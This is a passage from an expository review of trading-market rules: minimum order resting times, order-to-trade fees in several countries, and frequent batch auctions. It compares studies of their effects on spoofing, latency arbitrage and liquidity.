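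Cartea and Wang calculate that balance using values typical of nine Nasdaq shares in January 2014. A longer resting time or higher volatility widens the spread. The market maker also offers the smallest quantity the exchange allows, because every additional share lowers the expected profit. The wider spread and the small quantity both make liquidity worse.

The result on quantity is probably too strong. Each buyer in the model takes one share, and one arrives about every ten seconds, so a second share would almost never sell to an ordinary buyer within half a second but would still lose money in every sweep. Real buyers usually want many more shares, as the Apple data described earlier show.

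More surprisingly, the market maker's expected profit rises with the resting time, because the wider spread more than makes up for the losses from sweeps. But Cartea and Wang measure profit per order, and an order that rests longer meets more buyers, so profit per second could still be lower. They also cite a model by Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam in which longer resting times reduce market makers' profits. The prediction of wider spreads is more secure, since it follows directly from the greater risk.

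Cartea and Wang review some models with more favorable results for the rule. In one simulation of a stock-index futures market, spreads were slightly narrower with the rule, but the change was not statistically significant. The simulated traders behaved the same way with and without the rule, which excludes the response that Farmer and Skouras feared. Cartea and Wang did not include a spoofer in their own model and left the rule's effect on spoofing to future research.

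### Fewer crashes, slower recoveries

Supporters of resting times also hoped to prevent sudden crashes. *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016) tested this in a simulated market. Its slow traders either follow recent price trends or bet that the price will return to the share's underlying value. Its fast traders become active when the price moves sharply, place orders close to the best prices, and cancel any order they expect to lose money on. Each of the 50 runs lasted 1,200 one-minute sessions. The study defined a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes.

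Flash crashes occurred only in runs with fast traders, which averaged 4.6 crashes each. They happened because many fast traders sometimes sold aggressively at once and left a wide gap between bids and offers. The table compares several rules in the version of the market where fast traders' orders expire after 20 minutes.

| Rule for fast traders or the market | Flash crashes | Average length in minutes | Volatility of returns |
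|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.6 | 7.1 | 0.016 |
| No cancellation for 20 minutes | 1.0 | 26.3 | 0.007 |
| 1% fee on cancellations | 2.1 | 12.1 | 0.007 |
| 1% tax on trades | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0.009 |
| Five-minute halt after a 5% move | Unaffected by design | 13.3 | 0.010 |
| Five-minute halt before a 5% move can trade | None, by design | – | 0.005 |

The resting time and the cancellation fee reduced the number of crashes but made the remaining ones last longer. Fast traders help cause crashes, but they also help end them by returning with new orders once the price has moved. When they cannot cancel, or must pay to do so, the low quotes they placed during the crash stay in the book and hold the price down.

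The tax worked less well than the fee because it led fast traders to cancel any order whose expected profit did not cover the tax. Only extreme rates made much difference, and at 50% the crashes disappeared because the fast traders had almost left the market.

The simulation gives little support to a half-second minimum resting time. The shortest minimum it tested was one minute, 120 times as long. When orders expired after one minute anyway, banning earlier cancellation raised the average number of crashes from 4.7 to 7.1. The benefits appeared with minimums of three minutes or more.

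The definition of a flash crash may also make longer resting times look more effective than they were. With a 20-minute wait, the average crash lasted 26 minutes, close to the definition's 30-minute limit, so the count may have missed some falls that took longer to reverse. With a 40-minute wait, there were no flash crashes and volatility was as low as without fast traders, which suggests that the large falls had really stopped.

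The simulated market contains no spoofers, so these results are not evidence about manipulation. Its fast traders also do not act as market makers who can widen their spreads in response to the rule, as Cartea and Wang's fast trader does.

### The few real cases

Jacob Leal and Napoletano mention only two real uses of resting times, and doubt that much can be learned from either. ICAP, the broker that then owned the currency platform EBS, introduced a minimum life for quotes in June 2009. Until mid-2011, the Istanbul Stock Exchange did not let traders cancel limit orders during continuous trading. Oxera adds that some dark pools, private markets that do not display their orders, use resting times to stop traders from sending and cancelling small orders to find out what others want to trade.

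None of these works measures spoofing, latency arbitrage or spreads before and after an exchange introduced or removed a resting time. The arguments for and against resting times therefore rely almost entirely on models and reasoning. Economists have worked out the harm to liquidity in more detail than the benefit of reducing spoofing.

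## Order-to-trade limits and message fees

Unlike minimum resting times, fees on high order-to-trade ratios have been tried in several markets, and economists have compared those markets before and after the fees began. A trader's order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders, changes and cancellations it sends, divided by the number of trades it makes. Regulators associate a high ratio with spoofing, but market makers also send many messages for each trade. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange charged the first known fee of this kind in 2005, according to *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas. Exchanges in India, Italy and Norway followed between 2009 and 2012, and Canada's market regulator began charging for messages in 2012.

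### How an exchange computes the fee

Most of these fees include a free allowance that grows with the number of trades. With a single threshold, the formula is:

fee = rate × (orders − threshold × trades)

A trader pays no fee unless its ratio of orders to trades exceeds the exchange's threshold. With a threshold of 100, for example, a firm that makes 1,000 trades can send 100,000 orders free. Some exchanges charge higher rates at higher ratios, in bands like those of an income tax.

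Italy's stock exchange introduced its order-to-trade fee on 2 April 2012. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) reports that a firm paid one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, two cents above 500 and 2.5 cents above 1,000. The exchange counted every new order, whatever its price or purpose. It calculated the ratio daily, so a firm could not offset a busy day with a quiet one. It capped the fee at €1,000 per firm per day.

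The Oslo exchange was more selective. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) studied its fee in *Throttling hyperactive robots*. In September 2012, the exchange began charging 0.05 kroner, less than one euro cent, for each message above 70 per executed order in a month. It did not count orders that rested unchanged for more than one second, or changes that improved an order's price or quantity. It also ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner, which made it harder to lower the ratio with tiny trades, as Dalko and Wang expected spoofers to do.

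In 2012, India's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, ordered a fee that applied only to futures and options orders sent by algorithms. The National Stock Exchange's *Levy of charges for High Order to Trade Ratio* (2012) set out the terms. A firm paid one paisa, a hundredth of a rupee, for each order above 50 per trade and up to 250, and five paise for each order above 250. Orders entered or changed within 1% of the last traded price did not count, but all cancellations did. If a firm's order-to-trade ratio reached 500, it could not open new positions in the first 15 minutes of the next trading day.

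### One day's bill

Suppose three firms trade under the Italian fee. A market maker places 150,000 orders and makes 1,000 trades. Two spoofers each make 128 attempts a day in each of 100 stocks. Five of every 128 attempts succeed, the rate that Brogaard and colleagues found in Canada. Each success earns €10, and the false orders never trade. One spoofer places one false order per attempt, and the other places ten.

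| Firm | Orders | Trades | Ratio | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 150,000 | 1,000 | 150 | €500 |
| Spoofer, one false order per attempt | 25,600 | 500 | 51 | Nothing |
| Spoofer, ten false orders per attempt | 140,800 | 500 | 282 | €908 |

The market maker's first 100,000 orders are free and the other 50,000 cost a cent each, for a total fee of €500. If it earns half of a one-cent spread on 1,000 shares in every trade, it makes €5,000 before the fee and any losses from adverse selection, so the fee is a tenth of that amount.

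The first spoofer also makes €5,000 but pays nothing, even though 96% of its attempts fail. Doubling its attempts would double both its orders and its trades, so its ratio would stay at 51. A spoofer that succeeded every time would have a ratio of two. The second spoofer pays 18% of its profit, so its scheme is still well worth running.

The daily cap also limits the fee's effect on the heaviest users. A firm with 600,000 orders and 2,000 trades would owe €4,000 without the cap but pays only €1,000, and once it reaches the cap, every further order that day is free.

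Oslo's exemptions could remove the market maker's bill altogether. Without them, 80,000 of its orders would exceed the allowance of 70 per trade, which would cost it 4,000 kroner if it traded this way every day. But when the price moves, a market maker that keeps the same spread improves one of its two quotes and worsens the other, so only about half of its updates count, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out. That reduces the count from 150,000 orders to 75,000. If a fifth of those rest for more than a second, the count falls to 60,000, which is within the market maker's total allowance of 70,000, so it owes nothing.

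A spoofer can use the same exemption by waiting slightly more than a second before cancelling, so Oslo's fee works like a mild minimum resting time. Traders may still cancel sooner, but they must pay once they have used up their allowance.

India's exemption for orders near the last price protects much of the most effective spoofing. The false orders in the Canadian study all improved on the best price, so most would probably have been within 1% of the last trade, and only their cancellations would count. The first spoofer would make 25,100 cancellations, including cancellations of genuine orders that didn't trade. Its allowance would be 25,000, so it would pay one rupee for the day. The second would pay 1,765 rupees, about $30 at the time.

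### Why honest traders have high ratios

A market maker's ratio depends on how often it receives news that makes its quotes out of date. Khomyn and Putniņš (2021), in *Algos gone wild*, model a market maker that quotes on several exchanges at once. Their formula can be written as:

ratio = 2M(u + λ) / λ

M is the number of exchanges, λ is the number of trades per second across all of them, and u is the number of times per second the market maker receives news worth responding to. After each piece of news, the market maker sends two messages to every exchange, one to move the bid and one to move the offer. It does the same after each trade, because a trade is also news about what the share is worth.

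Suppose a share trades once every ten seconds and relevant news arrives every second. If all trading happens on one exchange, a market maker's order-to-trade ratio there is 22. If trading spreads evenly across ten exchanges, the ratio on each rises to 220, even though the market maker behaves the same way as before. The ratio would be 44 on an exchange with half of all trades and 440 on one with 5%. A fee on ratios above 100 would therefore apply to this market maker on the small exchange but not on the large one.

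The market maker in the model follows a source of news only if doing so reduces adverse selection losses by more than it costs. A message fee raises the cost of responding to that news, so Khomyn and Putniņš conclude that market makers would update their quotes less often and lose more to faster traders, which would worsen liquidity. They expect the most harm in volatile periods and in rarely traded shares, where honest trading produces the highest order-to-trade ratios and liquidity is often already poor.

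In their American data for 1998 to 2018, the ratio averaged 17 for individual stocks and 349 for exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. A fund's value changes whenever the prices of its assets change, so market makers update its quotes very often. Each additional exchange raised the ratio by about 8%, other things being equal, which is less than the formula implies, probably because market makers do not quote on every exchange.

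Khomyn and Putniņš also estimated how high the ratio should have been on 715 stock-days (one stock on one day) in November 2018. They accounted for the number of exchanges, the amount of trading, volatility and other features of each stock. To keep the estimate low, they assumed market makers followed only one source of news, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The actual ratio was higher than their estimate on 17% of the stock-days.

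They suggest that regulators investigate such spikes for spoofing, rather than every ratio above a fixed number. A spike wouldn't prove spoofing, though, because an honest market maker who follows several sources could also exceed the estimate. The method would also miss some spoofing. The first spoofer in the example has a ratio of 51, so its orders would lower the average in a fund where the usual ratio is 349.

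### What happened to liquidity

Researchers mostly used difference-in-differences to study the fees, but they chose quite different comparison groups.

| Fee | Threshold | What did not count | Comparison | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2012 | 100, daily | Nothing exempt | 51 Italian stocks and 51 similar stocks in other euro countries | Depth fell 20–30%; spreads did not change |
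| Oslo, September 2012 | 70, monthly | Orders resting over one second; improvements | Oslo stocks with high and low ratios | No significant change |
| India, October 2009 | Set daily ratio | Nothing exempt | Futures on 39 stocks and 39 similar stocks without futures | Spreads narrowed; depth rose about 15% |
| India, July 2012 | 50, daily | Human orders; orders within 1% of last price | Futures on 41 stocks and 41 similar stocks without futures | Spreads narrowed; most other measures did not change |
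| Canada, 2012 | None | Nothing exempt | – | Spreads widened 9% |

Friederich and Payne compared the two months before Italy's fee with the two months after it. They report that depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and by 30% across the five best price levels. Prices also moved about 45% further over ten trades, so large orders became more expensive to carry out. Depth also fell when the researchers combined the orders on all exchanges, so these effects were not simply the result of trading moving elsewhere. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the study as finding a 15% rise in spreads, but Friederich and Payne found no significant change.

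The percentage falls in depth may be somewhat too high because they appear to use the comparison stocks' starting depth as the base. Using the starting depth that the same regressions imply for the Italian stocks gives falls of about 16% and 22%, which are still large. The effect may also have faded. Friederich and Payne found the same results over four months, but Aggarwal and colleagues cite a study by Capelle-Blancard (2017) that found no significant effect on liquidity or volatility over a longer period.

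Oslo's results are less informative than they first appear. The average ratio across the exchange fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 16.7 in autumn 2012, but it was already down to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, mostly before the exchange announced the fee. Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks with high and low ratios and estimated that the fee reduced the ratio by 11, but this was not statistically significant. They also found that when a member firm's ratio in a stock was above 50 in May, it was on average 36% lower in September. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the fee, because unusually high ratios tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The fee may have left liquidity unharmed partly because it changed traders' behaviour so little.

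India's first fee is the clearest success. NSE imposed it in October 2009 because too many orders that rarely traded were slowing its systems. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the average order-to-trade ratio in the futures they studied fell by 4.2 from about 26, relative to the comparison stocks. Their measure of the quoted spread fell by about 0.06 percentage points from an average of 0.19% of the price. Some of the messages moved elsewhere, since ratios rose slightly in the same companies' ordinary shares, where the fee did not apply.

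One weakness of the comparison is that it sets futures against ordinary shares in other companies, and the two may respond differently to the same events. The researchers also could not find suitable matches for most of the largest companies, so the result may not hold for the most heavily traded futures.

Until 2012, Canada's regulator charged firms for market surveillance based on how many trades they made. It then began to count their messages as well, and at first firms did not know how much they would owe at the end of the month. As Jørgensen and colleagues recount, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2016) found that fast market makers reduced their activity, quoted spreads widened by 9% and small investors paid more to trade.

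Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, found that spreads widened but large institutional trades moved prices less than before. Small investors pay mainly the spread. A pension fund that buys over several hours also loses money when fast traders notice its buying and push up the price, so it can gain when they withdraw, even if the spread widens.

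### Which traders had to change

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions. Liquidity worsened in Italy and Canada, which had no such exemptions. America's DirectEdge exchange had a similar experience with a scheme that penalised firms for sending more than 100 messages per trade. According to Friederich and Payne, it dropped the scheme after three months in 2012, saying that it discouraged firms from posting orders at several price levels in less active stocks.

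India's first fee does not fit this explanation. Liquidity improved even though the fee had no exemptions and Aggarwal and colleagues compare its structure to Italy's. The two fees affected different traders. In India, the order-to-trade ratio fell significantly only among traders who were neither institutions nor securities firms trading with their own money. This group included informal fund managers as well as small investors, and sent about a third of all algorithmic orders. Securities firms did not significantly reduce their ratios, but they lost less to adverse selection when supplying liquidity. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the fee removed useless orders that had been hindering genuine market makers.

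In Italy, only seven of about 90 firms had average order-to-trade ratios above 100 before the fee, and three would have paid most of the charges, according to figures Friederich and Payne cite from the regulator. The sharp fall in depth suggests that these few firms were important market makers. The same fee design can therefore help or harm liquidity, depending on which firms send most of the messages.

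The Italian firms may also have been reacting to more than the fee. It was capped at about €250,000 a year per firm, but average ratios fell from between 30 and 200 to ten or less, and the exchange collected almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms wanted to avoid provoking the regulator into stricter measures. If so, the study measured the combined effect of the fee and that threat, and the fee alone might have had less effect on both ratios and depth.

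India's second fee was easy to avoid because it exempted orders within 1% of the last price. The share of orders outside that range fell by 13 percentage points relative to the comparison stocks, but the overall order-to-trade ratio did not fall. Firms seem to have moved their orders inside the range and kept sending as many as before. The quoted spread narrowed and prices became less volatile, but Aggarwal and colleagues found no improvement in depth.

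### No count of false orders

None of these studies measured spoofing. Italy's regulator wanted its fee partly because rapid cancellations could mislead people about the depth of the order book. But a fall in the order-to-trade ratio doesn't show whether the missing orders were false, since it could happen because a spoofer stopped or because a market maker updated its quotes less often.

Friederich and Payne offer indirect evidence that the lost depth in Italy was genuine. They argue that depth fell even at the best prices, where they would expect few false orders. This argument is weak because the false orders counted in Canada were at the best prices. Their stronger argument is that trades moved prices much further after the fee, which made trading more expensive, and losing false orders should not have had that effect. The fee could still have stopped some spoofing while driving away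 a larger amount of honest trading.

The Indian study comes closest to measuring latency arbitrage. It measures adverse selection by how far the price moves against the liquidity supplier in the five minutes after a trade. Adverse selection fell after the first fee, so market makers were losing less to better-informed or faster traders, but the measure cannot separate the two. Khomyn and Putniņš's model predicts the opposite effect for a fee that market makers themselves pay.

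### Thresholds in India and China since 2025

India has increased its penalties over time while exempting more orders. NSE's *High Order to Trade Ratio (OTR)* (2020) sets a charge of two paise per order above a ratio of 50, rising to 25 paise above 2,000. A firm that reaches 2,000 three times in 30 trading days cannot place new orders in the first 15 minutes of the next day. A firm that pays penalties on more than ten days in that period cannot trade with its own money for the first hour.

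Since 6 April 2026, however, the rule has hardly affected options, contracts giving the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) exempts option orders within 40% or 20 rupees of the last price, whichever range is wider. For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, the exempt range used to run from 99.25 to 100.75 rupees and now runs from 60 to 140. Orders that official market makers send in that role are also exempt. The charges have not changed, according to a notice from the smaller Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India, *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026).

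Other recent rules use the number of messages alone, not the ratio of messages to trades. India's BSE exchange has introduced a charge for brokers that send more than 100 million order messages a day. It began sending brokers their daily totals in January 2026, and it excuses each broker's first breach in a month, according to the broker Angel One. Under SEBI's 2025 rules for small investors, exchanges set a threshold of ten orders a second, above which customers must register the programs they write themselves. Brokers were not ready, and SEBI postponed the rules several times, finally to April 2026, according to Rediff's *Sebi Extends Retail Algo Trading Deadline to April 2026*.

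China's stock exchanges set much higher thresholds in July 2025. They class an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or 20,000 in one day. The exchange then requires more information about the owner's trading systems and may charge the owner higher fees. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop the account from trading.

A simple count catches some spoofing that a ratio misses. The first spoofer in the example paid nothing in Italy, but it sends 50,700 orders and cancellations a day, well over China's daily threshold. It could still stay below the threshold by splitting its trading across three accounts, unless the exchange recognised their common owner. An honest market maker with 150,000 orders a day would also cross the threshold. The Indian notices give no figures on whether the newer thresholds have reduced manipulation or affected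 liquidity, and China's rules are too recent for before-and-after studies like those of the 2009 and 2012 fees.

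## Batch auctions during the trading day

A message fee makes it more expensive for market makers to withdraw quotes that news has made out of date, whereas a batch auction gives them more time to do so. Most exchanges use continuous trading, processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Economists proposed replacing it with frequent batch auctions, held one after another throughout the day, to stop latency arbitrage.

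### How a batch sets one price

*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) describes the standard procedure. During each interval, traders can send, change or cancel orders, but they cannot trade or see each other's orders. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and how many sellers offer at each price. It fills orders at the price where supply meets demand, publishes the result and opens the next interval.

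Suppose an interval ends with these orders:

- Buyers want 400 shares at up to $100.02, 300 at up to $100.01 and 500 at up to $100.00.
- Sellers offer 200 shares at $99.99 or more, 300 at $100.00 or more and 400 at $100.01 or more.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.02 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| $100.01 | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| $100.00 | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |
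| $99.99 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |

More shares can trade at $100.01 than at any other price, so all trades happen at that price. Buyers who would have paid $100.02 save a cent a share, and sellers who would have accepted $99.99 receive two cents more.

At $100.01, sellers offer 200 more shares than buyers want. The exchange first fills the 500 shares offered at lower prices. That leaves buyers for only 200 of the 400 shares offered at exactly $100.01. Each seller at that price sells the same proportion of its order, whereas in continuous trading the seller whose order arrived first would usually trade first. If firm A offered 300 shares and firm B offered 100, A sells 150 and B sells 50, even if B's order arrived first.

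This way of rationing gives traders a reason to offer more shares than they want to sell, as the market-making firm Citadel Securities points out in *Market Lens* (2022). If B wants to sell 100 shares but offers 300, its order is as large as A's and each firm sells 100. B sells all it wanted to, but it risks having to sell the other 200 shares if more buyers appear.

### Why market makers lose the race

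Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) made the best-known case for batching in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $100.01, and public news raises their value to $100.10. Ten equally fast firms see the news, including the market maker. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy the shares. With N equally fast firms, the market maker's chance of losing this race is:

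chance of losing = (N − 1) / N

With ten firms, the chance is 90%. A loss costs the market maker nine cents a share, or $90, so it loses $81 on average each time this happens. It recovers the money by widening its spread.

Faster computers do not solve the problem, because the odds stay the same when every firm buys them. Budish and colleagues found that the typical arbitrage opportunity they studied lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed (cited in Twu and Wang, 2017, *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*).

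In a batch auction, the market maker's cancellation only has to arrive before the interval ends. Budish and colleagues suggest intervals such as a tenth of a second. With that interval, a market maker that is a ten-thousandth of a second slower than its rivals is at a disadvantage only when the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval.

Even then, the nine rivals gain nothing by being first. If all nine want the same 1,000 shares, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to about $100.10. The market maker sells at roughly what the shares are worth and loses almost nothing. Batching therefore makes the firms compete on price instead of speed.

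The theory predicts narrower spreads and greater depth. In a submission to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that the greater depth should make small flash crashes less likely.

### When some traders know more

Competition on price protects the market maker from news that several firms receive. It works less well when some traders have private information. Eibelshäuser and Smetak show why with an example in which a market maker has two shares to sell. The shares seem worthless, but each buy order is a sign that they are worth a dollar more. One or two buyers will arrive, with equal probability.

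In continuous trading, the market maker can ask $1 for the first share and raise the price to $2 after selling it. In a batch auction, it has to set both prices before it knows how many buyers there are. If it asks $1 for the first share and $2 for the second, it breaks even, because if there are two buyers, both pay $2.

But it can earn more by asking $1.50 for the first share. If one buyer arrives, it gains 50 cents. If two arrive, the price is still $2, so the higher asking price has cost it nothing.

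Competition does not remove this extra profit. Suppose a rival offers one share at $1.40. If one buyer arrives, the rival gains 40 cents. If two arrive, the second-cheapest offer sets the price at $1.50, and the rival loses 50 cents on a share worth $2. The rival would lose five cents on average, so it does not undercut the market maker.

In the full model, continuous trading costs investors less when trading is heavy and much of it comes from people with private information, while batching costs them less when public news is the main danger to market makers. Eibelshäuser and Smetak would remove the extra profit by letting traders make their orders depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction.

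### How often firms race

How much batching could save depends on how common these races are, but ordinary market data include only the winners. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange in about two months of 2015, which included the losers' failed attempts to trade or cancel. The researchers looked for moments when several firms tried to trade at or cancel the same quote at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

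Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had about one race per minute. Most races ended within a few hundred-thousandths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. But *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) reports that races produced 22% of trading volume and a third of adverse selection.

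Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about 0.005% of the value they trade, or €1 on a trade of €20,000. Removing it would reduce the cost of liquidity by about 17%. Budish (2023) uses these estimates in *Viewpoint*, a talk in favour of batch auctions. Investors would save that much only if a new design eliminated latency arbitrage without creating other costs, such as those in Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model.

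### Taiwan gives up its batches

Taiwan provides the best test of those other drawbacks, because its stock exchange used batch auctions throughout the trading day until 2020. Between 2010 and 2014, it gradually shortened the interval from 25 seconds to five. Twu and Wang studied up to 89 large stocks and found that liquidity was best with five-second intervals, but prices were most stable with ten and most efficient with 25. The share of auctions that produced a trade fell from about 80% at 25 seconds to 37% at five.

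On 23 March 2020, the exchange switched all its stocks to continuous trading. The pandemic makes the effect hard to measure, since a sell-off that month had already wiped out US$340 billion of market value in two weeks, according to Taipei Times (2020). The exchange also introduced new order types the same day, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *The Taiwan Monthly*. One of them, the immediate-or-cancel order, trades at once or not at all, which makes it convenient for latency arbitrage.

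The two most detailed comparisons reach opposite conclusions about the cost of trading.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | The 100 largest companies | All listed stocks |
| Before | November 2019 to January 2020 | The year before the switch |
| After | May to July 2020 | The year after the switch |
| Comparison | Similar Korean stocks | The Hong Kong market |
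| Other adjustments | Volume, volatility and trade size | None |
| Adverse selection | Rose 36% | Not measured |
| Spread | Effective spread rose 5% | Fell about 5%, inferred from volatility |
| Depth | Fell 3% at the best prices (weak evidence) | More than doubled across five price levels |

Indriawan and colleagues used difference-in-differences, matching each Taiwanese company with a Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility. They left out the worst months of the pandemic. Korea is a sensible comparison because both countries had early outbreaks and responded to them similarly. They measured adverse selection by how far the price moved against the liquidity supplier in the 15 seconds after a trade.

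In Taiwan, buying and then selling NT$100,000 of shares cost an average of about NT$224 in spreads before the switch and about NT$235 afterwards. The part due to adverse selection rose from NT$47 to NT$84, while the rest, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell from NT$177 to NT$151. Those other costs and profits may have fallen because market makers no longer had to wait five seconds to sell shares they did not want to hold, or because more of them were competing.

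Adverse selection in Taiwan rose by about 80% before any adjustment. Comparing Taiwan with Korea and adjusting for volume, volatility and trade size reduces the estimate to 36%. The effect on total trading cost varied by stock. In the least traded third of the sample, the saving offset the higher adverse selection, so the total cost did not change.

The size of these effects is uncertain because batch auctions have no continuously quoted spread, so Indriawan and colleagues treated the best unfilled orders after each auction as the bid and the offer. In their March 2021 draft, which used a 30-second measure and somewhat different calculations, adverse selection rose by only 8% to 24%. The part of the spread that appeared to fall in the later version rose in that draft. But adverse selection and the total cost of trading rose in both versions.

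Adjusting for volume and volatility may also remove some of the switch's effect, because the switch itself increased both. As in the Indian study of message fees, the measure of adverse selection does not isolate losses to faster traders, so it gives only indirect evidence of more latency arbitrage.

Citadel Securities' evidence on spreads is much weaker. The firm estimated spreads from how much prices moved over two minutes, which fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%. But prices move for many reasons besides the spread. The effective spread in Indriawan and colleagues' sample was 0.22%, about 15 times as large, so the two figures probably measure different things. Citadel Securities also has a commercial interest in continuous trading.

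The firm also overstated how much more volume rose in Taiwan than in Hong Kong. Volume rose 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and the firm subtracted one from the other to get 15%. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 gives an extra increase of about 8%, close to the 6% that Indriawan and colleagues found.

The firm's finding on depth is more persuasive. In Taiwan, the average number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million. Depth in Hong Kong hardly changed, although trading boomed there too. Indriawan and colleagues counted only the shares available at the best prices, so both results could be right. Continuous trading may have made small trades slightly more expensive and very large trades easier.

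The evidence better supports the conclusion that adverse selection increased and that ordinary trades in the largest, busiest stocks became somewhat more expensive. The effects may have been different for smaller companies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found improved liquidity and price efficiency in small and medium-sized companies after the switch. However, fast traders received a disproportionate share of the benefits, and private individuals trading the smaller companies' shares lost more than before. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite a 2020 draft by Riccò and Wang as finding narrower spreads under batching, so this result may also depend on the method or the choice of stocks.

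Taiwan's intervals lasted five seconds, while Budish and colleagues proposed a tenth of a second. The shorter interval would still protect market makers from most races, but it would let them sell unwanted shares much sooner. The Taiwanese estimates of the total cost may therefore not apply to the proposal.

### Europe's sub-second auctions

European exchanges have run much faster auctions, though only alongside continuous trading. These periodic auctions grew quickly after the European Union's MiFID II rules took effect in 2018 and restricted trading in dark pools. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) investigated whether traders were using the auctions to get around the restrictions, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Publishes Final Report On Frequent Batch Auctions* (2019). The auctions still accounted for only about 1.5% of trading volume in January 2019.

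In *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (2023), Zhang and Ibikunle used the restrictions to study the auctions. More trading in periodic auctions was associated with less adverse selection, as Budish and colleagues had predicted, but also with worse liquidity and less efficient prices. The spread widened relative to the share price, according to *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024).

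The finding on liquidity is less certain than the one on adverse selection. In a preprint, *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, Zhang and Ibikunle (2021) concluded that the auctions improved liquidity, though not enough to offset the harm from the restrictions. The published article links the auctions themselves to a decline in liquidity. Both versions report that adverse selection fell.

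Europe's auctions are also a poor test of the original proposal, because they took most of their prices from elsewhere. ESMA found that 99.9% of the orders in them followed a reference price from another market, and about 80% of trades were priced halfway between the best bid and offer in continuous trading. If every exchange switched to batch auctions, there would be no continuous market to copy prices from.

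### The cost of waiting

Batching also delays price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into prices. If news arrives just after an auction, no trade can reflect it until the next one. For news that arrives at a random moment, the average delay is half the interval between auctions. That delay was 2.5 seconds in Taiwan and would be 0.05 seconds in Budish and colleagues' example.

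This delay did not clearly make prices less efficient for Taiwan's largest stocks. After the switch to continuous trading, only one of Indriawan and colleagues' four main measures of efficiency improved, and the others did not change significantly. Lee, Riccò and Wang's results suggest that the delay did more harm to the stocks of smaller companies.

Economists have tried to find an interval that balances this delay against the speed race. Du and Zhu (2017) show that if news arrives at scheduled times, auctions should occur as often as the news. If it arrives at random, they should occur much more often, so that traders can respond promptly. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that Du and Zhu's estimate is a few auctions per second, while Fricke and Gerig (2018) estimate an interval of about half a second for American shares. Twu and Wang applied both models to Taiwan and estimated an ideal interval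 of about two seconds.

In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2019) found that one-second batches would produce nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while one-minute batches would make crashes less severe. One-second batches may therefore do little to prevent a crash, even though they would stop most latency races.

### False orders between auctions

Spoofing works only if other traders see the false order. In a sealed batch, other traders can't see a large offer that arrives during the interval, so they don't lower their bids because of it. If the spoofer cancels the offer before the auction, it has no effect.

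But exchanges usually publish some orders between auctions. After each batch, Taiwan's exchange showed the unfilled orders at the five best prices on each side, much as Budish and colleagues recommend. A spoofer who wanted to buy could offer to sell 10,000 shares slightly above the likely auction price. If the offer didn't trade, it would appear among the published orders and make it look as though someone had many shares to sell. Other traders might then lower their prices for the next auction, and the spoofer could cancel the offer and buy from them.

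Batching makes the second half of this scheme safer for the spoofer than it is in continuous trading. Once the false offer is visible, nobody can trade against it until the next auction, and the spoofer can cancel it before then, just as an honest market maker can withdraw an old quote. In the Apple data described earlier, a sell order at the best price in a similarly lopsided book had a 10.5% chance of trading within one second. The spoofer's main risk is in the first auction, when an unexpected price rise could fill the false offer.

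The limit on the number of cycles is also too loose to matter much. Taiwan's trading day of four and a half hours had about 3,240 five-second intervals. If each attempt took two intervals, a spoofer could make about 1,600 attempts a day in one stock, compared with the average of 128 that Brogaard and colleagues counted in Canada. With intervals of a tenth of a second, the limit would be 50 times higher.

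An exchange could set a minimum resting time by requiring published orders to stay in the book for at least one more auction. This should cost honest market makers less than a minimum resting time does in continuous trading. If public news makes an offer out of date, several firms will compete to buy the shares and push the auction price towards their new value, so the market maker has to sell, but at a fair price. This supports Farmer and Skouras's view that resting times are acceptable only alongside reforms such as batch auctions. The market maker would still lose money if only one trader had the news.

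The rule would deter spoofers only if their false offers were likely to trade in the extra auction. An offer far above the market price would be unlikely to trade there either, although it would be less likely to mislead anyone.

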